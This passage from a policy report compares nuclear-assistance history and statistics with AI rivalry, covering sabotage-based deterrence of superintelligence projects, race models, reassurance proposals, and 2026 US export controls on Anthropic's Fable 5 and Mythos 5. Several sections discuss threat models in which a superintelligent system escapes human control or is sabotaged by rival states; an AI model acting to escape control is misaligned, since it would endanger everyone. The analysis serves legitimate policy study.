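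This comparison cannot fully separate the effect of technical trust from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was friendlier to the United States, badly short of money and openly worried about the security of its weapons, any of which could have made cooperation easier. The Chinese exchanges ended in a political scandal about spying. Trust between scientists may have helped in the Russian case, but it may also have grown because the governments had already decided to cooperate. The cases also come from different periods, and the locks became more complex between the 1960s and the 1990s.

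It is also hard to know how much the American disclosure changed in the Soviet Union, because Soviet commanders already had strong reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons and the country developed its own locks. Ding's mechanism mainly explains whether a government that wants to share safety technology can do so, not why it wants to. A willing government may also face legal barriers. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its arsenal, but American officials worried that supplying advanced locks would break commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

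Even locks on nuclear weapons can strengthen an arsenal, because a government that trusts them can spread its weapons among more bases or keep them readier for use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar warning from the Soviet case and suggests that talks on AI risk management or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation on AI. It also concludes that contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

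The United States and China found such contact easier to maintain on civilian nuclear matters. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement in this field. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

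## What statistical comparisons of nuclear assistance show

Unlike the archival cases, statistical studies cover most of the world over about fifty years, including the many times a state could have helped another build a bomb but did not.

### Help towards a first bomb

The main study of why states give nuclear help is political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), which examined "sensitive nuclear assistance" to countries without nuclear weapons. The term covers help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help with plants that could produce either. It excludes missiles, bombers, ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges.

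Each observation in the study pairs a country able to supply such help with a possible recipient in one year between 1951 and 2000. For example, France and Israel in 1960 are one observation, and the United States and Israel in 1960 are another. In a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig lists only 12 recipients and six suppliers (France, China, Pakistan, the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany), in 14 pairs.

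Kroenig found that states were more likely to help a country with which they shared an enemy and less likely to help one over which they could project power, meaning that they could put an army on its territory. States that depended on a superpower for their security were also less likely to help anyone. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave less help, and economic motives seemed to matter little, according to a summary in Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

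Kroenig (2010) explained the reasoning in a talk on his book. A country's bomb deters invasion, so a state that could have invaded loses a military option and much of its power to threaten. It also loses influence over friends that acquire the bomb, because they need less protection. A weak state that could never have invaded loses nothing from this deterrence, and may even gain from helping if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival. Superpowers can intervene almost anywhere, so they oppose nuclear transfers everywhere and put pressure on the states they protect.

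These are differences in likelihood, and the 14 pairs include plenty of exceptions. France, West Germany and Italy were American allies when they supplied nuclear technology. Washington pressed them, but the French foreign minister rejected Kissinger's appeal over Pakistan in 1976. The Soviet Union helped China even though it was a superpower that could have invaded across their long land border. West Germany and Brazil had no obvious common enemy. Their cooperation grew out of a 1975 deal for power reactors, so West Germany's motive looks more commercial, an explanation Kroenig rejects.

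The companion article uses data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how much having received this help changed a country's chance of getting a bomb in a given year. Help multiplied the chance by about eight across all countries, and by about four among the 18 that already had weapons programmes. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries, the figure rose to about thirteen. Industrial capacity had a larger effect. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to get a bomb as similar countries without that capacity.

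A supplier's refusal can therefore slow a poor country far more than a rich one. Britain and France could both build a bomb without American help, so American opposition was less likely to succeed.

### Civilian nuclear cooperation

Help with peaceful nuclear technology is much more common, which makes it easier to study statistically. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers favoured their military allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, treats alliances and shared enemies as separate influences on civilian aid.

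It is less clear whether civilian aid helps a country get a bomb. In the dissertation, Fuhrmann found that countries receiving it were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, because the aid gives them trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy. But when Kroenig tested help with building reactors, he found no such increase, and in some versions of his model the recipients were less likely to get a bomb. He suggested that countries may have given up the weapons option in return for the reactors. The two measure aid differently, since Fuhrmann counts agreements of many kinds and Kroenig counts help with construction.

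Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that energy programmes improve a country's technical ability to build a bomb but also create political obstacles to building one. Other governments are more likely to notice a weapons effort in a country with a nuclear industry, and that country has more to lose from sanctions. Given this disagreement, civilian aid is at best an uncertain sign that a supplier has accepted a rival's weapons. American nuclear trade with India after 2008 is similarly hard to interpret.

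### Resistance, attacks and sanctions

In a later study, Kroenig asked why great powers resisted some nuclear programmes more strongly than others between 1945 and 2000. He tested the theory that they oppose their enemies' programmes and worry less about their friends' against the theory that they oppose programmes in any country where they could use force. He found some support for both, but significantly more for the second. This fits Washington's early hostility to the British, French and Israeli programmes, and implies that friendship alone is a weak reason to expect a great power to tolerate a nuclear programme.

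*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the most severe kind of opposition, attacks on nuclear programmes. Its dataset covers pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 and includes both attacks and cases in which a government seriously considered one. Attacks were more likely between countries that had already fought each other and had divergent foreign policy interests, and when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic. Iran and Iraq, which bombed each other's reactors during a war, fit this pattern. The dataset also includes Kennedy's interest in striking China, although no attack followed.

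Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines sanctions, a milder tool, using data on all countries from 1950 to 2000 and whether they started nuclear weapons programmes. After Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States economically or for security were less likely to start a programme. Sanctions on programmes already under way usually failed.

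Miller attributes the contrast to a selection effect. Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If the threat of sanctions stops those 15 from starting, the United States will impose sanctions only on the other five. If four of the five carry on, sanctions will appear to fail 80 per cent of the time in a list of active programmes, because the list omits the three-quarters of governments that the threat stopped.

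The same problem affects studies of attacks, since a government that fears an attack may never build a facility that could be attacked. It also affects estimates of how often opposition gives way to acceptance. Most cases in which opposition worked early are never observed, so acceptance looks more common than it is.

The timing Miller identifies has other possible explanations. Nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls in the same decade, and the Soviet Union was also restraining its allies. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, critics complained that he had neglected the Soviet role and the supply of technology. Alexander Lanoszka's case studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea support only part of Miller's argument. As HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, summarises them, American coercion mattered less than scholars assume, and an ally's economic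 or technological dependence did more to stop a programme. The two accounts could be compatible if dependent allies anticipated American displeasure and gave way before anyone threatened them.

### Why the data do not record a change of policy

Two of these studies measure assistance and two measure opposition. Miller's study of sanctions measures how opposition affects countries that might build a bomb. In each study, a year in which nothing happened could mean several things.

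| Outcome | Response it measures | What its absence could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Help towards a first bomb | Assistance | Opposition, indifference or quiet acceptance |
| Civilian nuclear agreement | Assistance with peaceful technology | Refusal, or no request for help |
| Resistance by a great power | Opposition | Acceptance, or pressure that stayed secret |
| Attack on a programme, or serious consideration of one | Opposition by force | Acceptance, or milder opposition |
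| Start of a weapons programme | Effect of the threat of sanctions | Fear of sanctions, or no interest in a bomb |

None of the studies directly measures a government's move from opposition to acceptance or assistance. A study that did so would have to collect every case in which a government had opposed a programme and follow each one until the opposition ended, if it did. US policy towards the French programme, for example, would count as opposition in 1964 and as assistance from the early 1970s. The existing studies mainly compare pairs of countries, and a condition that distinguishes France from Egypt may not separate Johnson's policy towards France from Nixon's.

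Kroenig came closest to addressing the question in remarks about China, which had given nuclear assistance to Pakistan, Iran and Algeria. He suggested that China's growing ability to send forces abroad might be making it more cautious about nuclear exports. That would be a change in one country's policy, but from assistance towards opposition.

The assistance data also leave out the best-known American cases. The data cover only help to countries without nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had already tested bombs when they received American help. Most of the help to France concerned missiles, which the definition also excludes. Kroenig's results therefore explain who helps create a new nuclear power, but a government may think differently about helping an existing one.

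Starting in 1951 also leaves out the wartime work of British scientists at Los Alamos. If that counted as sensitive assistance, it would support the finding on shared enemies and contradict the finding that powerful states refuse to help.

### Few cases and secret help

With so few transfers, one or two cases can decide a result. Only three of the nine countries that acquired a bomb between 1945 and 2000 had received sensitive assistance: China, Israel and Pakistan. Kroenig's estimate stayed statistically significant when he removed any one of them, but not when he removed any two. He reported this in a note and called it unsurprising, since only one positive case would remain. Even with all three included, his standard error implies that sensitive assistance could plausibly multiply a country's chance of acquiring a bomb by anywhere from 2 to 28.

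Doubts about this kind of evidence apply to more than one dataset. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell re-examined the variables that researchers had used to explain the spread of nuclear weapons. He found that many of the results were fragile and that the variables predicted new cases poorly. Bell studied the choice to build weapons, but studies of assistance cover even fewer events.

Some cases of nuclear assistance may be missing from the data because they were kept secret. Kroenig required at least two sources for each transfer and argued that missing cases were not a serious problem, because secret transfers "generally become known within a few years". But Pakistan began helping Iran, one of his own cases, in 1987, and outsiders learned the main facts only after international inspectors investigated Iran's enrichment programme in 2003. A dataset compiled in 2000 would probably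 have missed it.

The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Friendly governments have little reason to expose each other's secrets, so undiscovered help may be more common among allies. If so, the data understate the importance of alliances. The record of attacks that governments considered has a different bias. Historians know about Kennedy's plans because the United States opened many of its files, but records of comparable Soviet and Chinese discussions are harder to find.

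### Shared adversaries, alliances and the archives

Both the statistics and the archives show that powerful states resist new nuclear forces, even those of friendly states. The United States is not among Kroenig's six suppliers, and it made even Britain and France wait years for help. Both sources also show that a shared adversary makes help more likely. The clearest case in Kroenig's data is China's transfers to Pakistan, since both countries saw India as an enemy.

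The statistical comparisons and the archives differ on timing and sometimes on motive. Neither the Soviet threat nor America's ability to project power over France changed much between 1964 and 1970, so neither can explain Nixon's reversal of policy toward France. Taliaferro found in *Defending frenemies* that every administration from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush aimed to contain Soviet influence, yet American policy moved between pressure and tolerance. The archives point to leaders' beliefs, the hope of gaining influence and changes in the law, none of which Kroenig's three strategic conditions measure.

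A dataset that records only whether two countries shared an enemy can't show whether the Soviet Union helped China mainly to strengthen it against the United States or to gain influence over it. Kroenig attributes the help partly to Soviet fear of an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. But Moscow had promised China the sample bomb ten months before that crisis, when Khrushchev wanted Mao's support. The United States was a shared enemy at both times.

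It is harder to establish whether a formal alliance makes nuclear assistance more likely beyond the effect of a shared adversary, because countries often form alliances in response to a shared adversary. The Soviet Union and China signed their 1950 treaty largely out of fear of the United States and a revived Japan, and the same fear later gave Moscow a reason to share nuclear technology. In a model that includes both variables, an effect that appears to come from the alliance may actually come from the shared adversary. The model may also understate the adversary's effect, because it compares countries with the same alliance status and so leaves out any assistance that the adversary encouraged by bringing about an alliance.

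Fuhrmann's results suggest that alliances make civilian nuclear trade more likely. But of Kroenig's 14 pairs of countries involved in sensitive assistance, only the Soviet Union and China had a mutual defence treaty when the help began. This doesn't show that treaties are irrelevant, because most defence treaties of the period tied a smaller country to a superpower, and superpowers had the strongest reasons to refuse such help.

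Alliances may also reduce the demand for help, perhaps because protected countries never ask for it. In Kroenig's model of which countries acquire nuclear weapons, those with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to do so, but the evidence was weak and disappeared among countries that already had weapons programmes.

American policy towards countries that already had a bomb gives more support to the view that treaties matter. Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan, India and China all shared an adversary with the United States at some point after building nuclear weapons. Only Britain and France, the two treaty allies, received substantial American help with their nuclear forces. Six countries are too few for a statistical test, and Israel, Pakistan and India were also not recognized as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China was recognized, but the United States still stopped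 short of helping with its missiles.

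## Models and war games of AI rivalry

No government has yet had to decide whether to accept a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers who ask what governments would do rely on simple models, role-playing games and comparisons with nuclear weapons. Most of this work concerns the United States and China.

### Nuclear weapons and AI on five points

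A nuclear test shows everyone that a state has the bomb, and Washington's bargains with Israel and Pakistan relied partly on promises not to test. AI has no equivalent event, because general models improve from one release to the next and experts disagree about which level of ability matters. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many experts expect AI to match people at most mental tasks within a decade, while a few think it already does. Without a visible threshold, an opponent never has to accept that its rival has acquired the capability. That makes open acceptance less likely and favours long, mild opposition such as export controls.

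AI is also easier to copy. A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained model is a computer file, and anyone with its weights and enough chips can run it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights and warn that it could undermine controls on chips. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Copying makes prevention more likely to fail, so acceptance becomes more likely. But copying a model doesn't make a country fully independent, because the file doesn't give it the means to train a successor.

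AI's civilian uses also make governments more likely to accept a rival's military AI, because they raise the economic cost of opposing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when outsiders can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the economy and the armed forces don't depend heavily on it. AI fits neither condition well, so controls on military AI also affect civilian users and cost the opposing government's own exporters sales.

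Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be an exception, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. That seems doubtful, because the companies that hope to build superintelligence already sell general models, and an outsider may not be able to tell which data centres they are using for which purpose. Katzke and Futerman concede that the distinction would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips.

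Progress in AI is only partly observable. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its power consumption gives a further clue, but neither shows how capable the model inside is. Rendall and colleagues say that tests of AI abilities are also imprecise and often misleading. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, a government with poor information may wait too long or attack a programme that has hardly advanced. Poor information therefore makes a government more likely to accept a rival's programme by default in calm times and to attack it mistakenly in a crisis.

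A country's first few nuclear weapons mainly protect it from invasion, but a large lead in AI might let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. That would make the capability far more harmful to the rival, and the rival more likely to try to prevent it.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how AI could undermine deterrence. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, then shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale argues that this is physically possible but has been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would shift to missile defence. He thinks AI could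 cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's figures do not support so large a reversal. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor in his example down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and it would take a hundredfold cut to reach $100,000. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and overheads make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on production, including manual work and materials. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too, because much of their price reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But similar savings would be needed across most of production to cut total costs even tenfold.

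Rendall and colleagues discuss the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. A government may still act without proof that AI would give a rival a decisive lead. If it sees even a modest chance of such a lead, it may fear a rival's AI more than it would fear another country's first nuclear bomb.

Five of the seven candidate conditions from the nuclear record, such as a shared adversary, could matter for AI as they did for missiles. The other two differ for AI because a government will find it harder to know that prevention has failed, and harder to limit further spread once it has given a model's weights to one ally.

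### Where the nuclear analogy helps and where it misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. The analogy provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability. It also widens the range of policies people will consider, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

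Some studies of AI rivalry also draw warnings from nuclear history. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that the United Nations create an international body to control atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and doubts that a leading AI laboratory could keep its main ideas secret for long, even with security like that at Los Alamos.

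The nuclear analogy misleads when people copy an institution without the conditions that made it work. Many proposals for AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software changes quickly and is easy to hide. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger of AI.

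The review's favourable verdict is partly due to how it selected works. It includes only those that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, which leaves out writers who found the comparison useless. The review also acknowledges that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can rerun it with different policies to see which ones mattered.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

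*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known adaptation of nuclear strategy to AI, argues that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

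Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state racing to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the system could threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They describe responses that escalate from spying to hidden interference, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

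The threat of sabotage has to stop a state from developing a capability, whereas nuclear deterrence discourages a state from using weapons it already has. Such a threat therefore resembles the American plans to attack China's nuclear programme before 1964 more than the later stand-off between nuclear powers.

The argument assumes that rivals can detect a dangerous project, can distinguish it from ordinary AI services, and will have time to respond. It also assumes that the project stays vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still interfere with the project.

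The paper's own forecast makes that last assumption less likely to hold. It predicts that AI systems doing AI research without human help could compress a decade of progress into a year, even if they sped up research only tenfold. A year's work would then take about five weeks, and a rival would have only that long to notice, decide and act. The rival could strike before automated research began, but it would then have weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

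In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) object that the stand-off is stable only while projects remain visible and easy to sabotage. Projects probably meet both conditions now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change. Security at the main AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. They rate the risk of war under such a regime as high. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means for a coordinated halt to AI development, so they are comparing sabotage with an alternative they already favour.

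Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They suggest that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. Companies could build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and governments could make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions.

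These measures would help, but inspections and limits on fortification would probably require lengthy treaty negotiations. That would weaken one of the theory's main attractions, since Hendrycks and colleagues say the stand-off requires no such negotiations.

If the theory is right, each rival would threaten the other over any bid for dominance but accept its everyday AI, and both would keep adopting AI-enabled weapons. The United States drew a similar line for Pakistan when it concentrated on preventing a nuclear test, but a bid for dominance through AI may be much harder to recognise than a test.

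### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Some American writers want the United States to race to build superintelligence before China does. They assume superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude from them that racing would be self-defeating.

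If the advantage really is decisive, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, in which case the United States has no reason to race them.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- The rivals think they may win, in which case the race is close and the United States has no spare time for safety.

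Rivals can keep up if they can steal the research, but preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack.

Winning the race would bring two further dangers. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a system under control would give enormous power to the few people who directed it, which could end the democracy that the winning country had raced to defend.

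Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They reject the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Restraint is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

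These numbers come from the paper, but its printed table seems to have two of them reversed. If the row player's result is listed first, as is usual, the table gives 2 to the side that holds back alone and 0 to the side that races. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

The conclusion depends on the low value assigned to racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government might well assign the higher value if it believed that it could win without a war and keep control of the system. The danger to democracy may not change its mind, because the officials who choose to race could be the ones who gain the power, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose.

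### Reassuring a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it has a chance of getting far ahead in AI. They doubt that a decisive lead is technically possible, but rivals that fear one may still start a war to prevent it. The United States could reduce this fear by credibly committing not to "trample" other states, Patell and Guest's term for using powerful AI to threaten their survival.

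This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Even a sincere promise may not last, because power may change the aims of the president who made it, and a successor may have different aims.

States often show good intentions by accepting a loss, but this is informative only if the loss falls on a government that breaks its promise. If the United States simply spent a large sum to show goodwill, a government that planned to attack its rivals later would gladly spend the same sum, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until its lead is secure. Damage to a government's reputation does penalize a broken promise, but is probably too small a penalty to deter a state that could dominate the world. A larger penalty would be the loss of valuable assets placed in escrow, which the United States would get back only if it kept its word. Nobody has tried this on anything close to the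 necessary scale.

More ambitiously, the United States could make trampling impossible by building AI systems that are unable to help with it or always refuse to. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to confirm that no secret system existed and that the permitted ones would not help to design a successor without the restriction. More simply, a developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how it wants its model to behave, though this would signal restraint without guaranteeing it.

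Patell and Guest do not claim that such measures could reassure a rival certain of American victory and hostility. Real governments would be less sure. They may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. As an invented example, if a rival put each of these three possibilities at 50 per cent, given the ones before it, it would see a 12.5 per cent chance of the United States using a decisive lead against it. Halving only the last probability would reduce the total to about 6 per cent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse risk. Partial reassurance can therefore be useful. A rival that expects to catch up would need it only until it does.

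In the nuclear cases, the state seeking acceptance usually offered to keep its weapon hidden or limited. Patell and Guest want the leading state to limit what it would do with its weapon. Such limits could make a rival more willing to accept American AI, but they give the United States no reason to accept the rival's.

### How sure a rival government would be

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and a physical attack could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China taking that risk to stop an activity that seems harmless.

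They do not rule it out. A government might accept the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. They do not find officials' disbelief altogether reassuring either, since it may also lead officials to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

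These authors disagree mainly about how confident a rival government would be, while it could still act, that a lead in AI was about to become decisive.

| Work | Would rivals believe it in time? | Expected response | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Sabotage, or the threat of it | Keep projects visible and vulnerable |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, by assumption | Attack or theft | A verified agreement not to build superintelligence |
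| Patell and Guest | Possibly, even if the belief is wrong | Some risk of preventive war | Credible promises not to exploit a lead |
| Rendall and colleagues | Probably not without clear evidence | Preventive war doubtful, but possible in a crisis | More work on safety and no provocation of a race |

The nuclear record partly supports the doubters. In 1964 American officials decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme, even though China, unlike either side today, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But those officials expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, whereas a government that believed Hendrycks and colleagues would expect far worse consequences from a rival's superintelligence.

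A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has not decided to tolerate a rival's attempt to build it, and may begin to oppose the project once the evidence improves. Pimpale warns that this could be too late, because interference works only before the rival's lead becomes large. After that, the rival would also have little reason to sign a treaty that mainly protected the government that had fallen behind.

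### War games and race models

War games could in principle show how people behave when they are unsure about a rival's progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies and facilitators judge the results of their decisions. According to Katzke and Futerman, sides that were losing the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the losing sides felt justified because no treaty protected other states' autonomy once one side had transformative AI.

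That outcome fits the fear of preventive war, but the published evidence is too thin to show how likely such a war is. It consists of patterns that facilitators noticed over four years, without a controlled comparison of different rules. Players in a game about transformative AI also expect it to arrive, so they are unlikely to share the disbelief that Rendall and colleagues expect from real officials, and they lose nothing if the game ends in war. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a treaty, vary how much each side knew about the other's progress, and count the attacks.

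*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as they become more hostile to one another. Knowing more about one another's abilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions. Inspections that reveal a rival's exact progress could therefore do harm, even if inspections that only confirm compliance do not.

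*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Both findings complicate the case for assistance. Helping the closest rival improve its AI could make the race closer and more dangerous, and even help with safety might lead the rival to use its systems earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard a large lead by one side as the main danger. The models cannot settle this disagreement because each depends on different assumptions about what a lead is worth and how precautions affect speed.

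### What would count as accommodation of AI

A claim that one government has accommodated another's AI needs evidence that the government first opposed the capability, then chose to stop while it still had some means of opposition.

Acceptance would be the likeliest explanation if a government did several of these things:

- It lifts controls aimed at a rival's ability to build AI, although it could still enforce them.
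- It stops pressing other countries to withhold chips or expertise from the rival.
- It signs an agreement that restricts particular uses of AI but leaves both sides' frontier programmes in place.
- Its military plans treat the rival's capability as permanent, and it no longer funds efforts to delay it.

Assistance would let the rival do something new on its own. Examples are handing over a model's weights, teaching engineers to train a successor, or selling chips that the seller cannot switch off remotely. Sharing methods for securing weights or keeping a model under control would also count, though these might improve safety more than military power.

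A subscription to a foreign company's model would not count as accepting or assisting a rival's independent military capability, because it provides only access. A hotline for AI accidents would not count either, and governments may want one because they still see each other's systems as a threat. Chip sales are harder to classify. A government may relax its export controls because it has accepted a rival's progress, because its companies want the revenue, or because it hopes to keep the rival dependent on its chips. Dependence is the more likely goal if the government also tries to stop the rival from making its own chips.

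## How the United States has treated allies' access to AI and their own military AI

In 2025 and 2026 the US government several times restricted friendly countries' use of American AI, and each time it later loosened the restriction. Nearly all of these decisions concerned access to American models or chips, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would treat an ally that built its own military AI, as several European countries are trying to do.

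### The June 2026 controls on Fable and Mythos

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Both are good at finding software flaws, which helps people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. Fable 5 has safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, and some of those safeguards are lifted in Mythos 5.

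On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the document an "is-informed letter". Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that a particular product needs a licence, without writing a rule for the whole industry.

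The order made no exception for allies, and it covered even the Canadians and Britons on Anthropic's own staff. Because Anthropic could not check nationalities, it switched off both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the order took it away days later.

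Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations, all of them American. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including many of the largest American companies. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) adds that it included government agencies.

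The new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let the listed organisations give their foreign employees access. Officials were now restricting access by an institution's country instead of a person's nationality, so a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 but a British ministry could not.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that both models were available again the next day. Not all allies regained access at once. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos at the beginning of July and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor. The Commerce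 Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### Why officials acted

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the controls were necessary, but he cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's report, likewise attributed the administration's approach to concern about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries.

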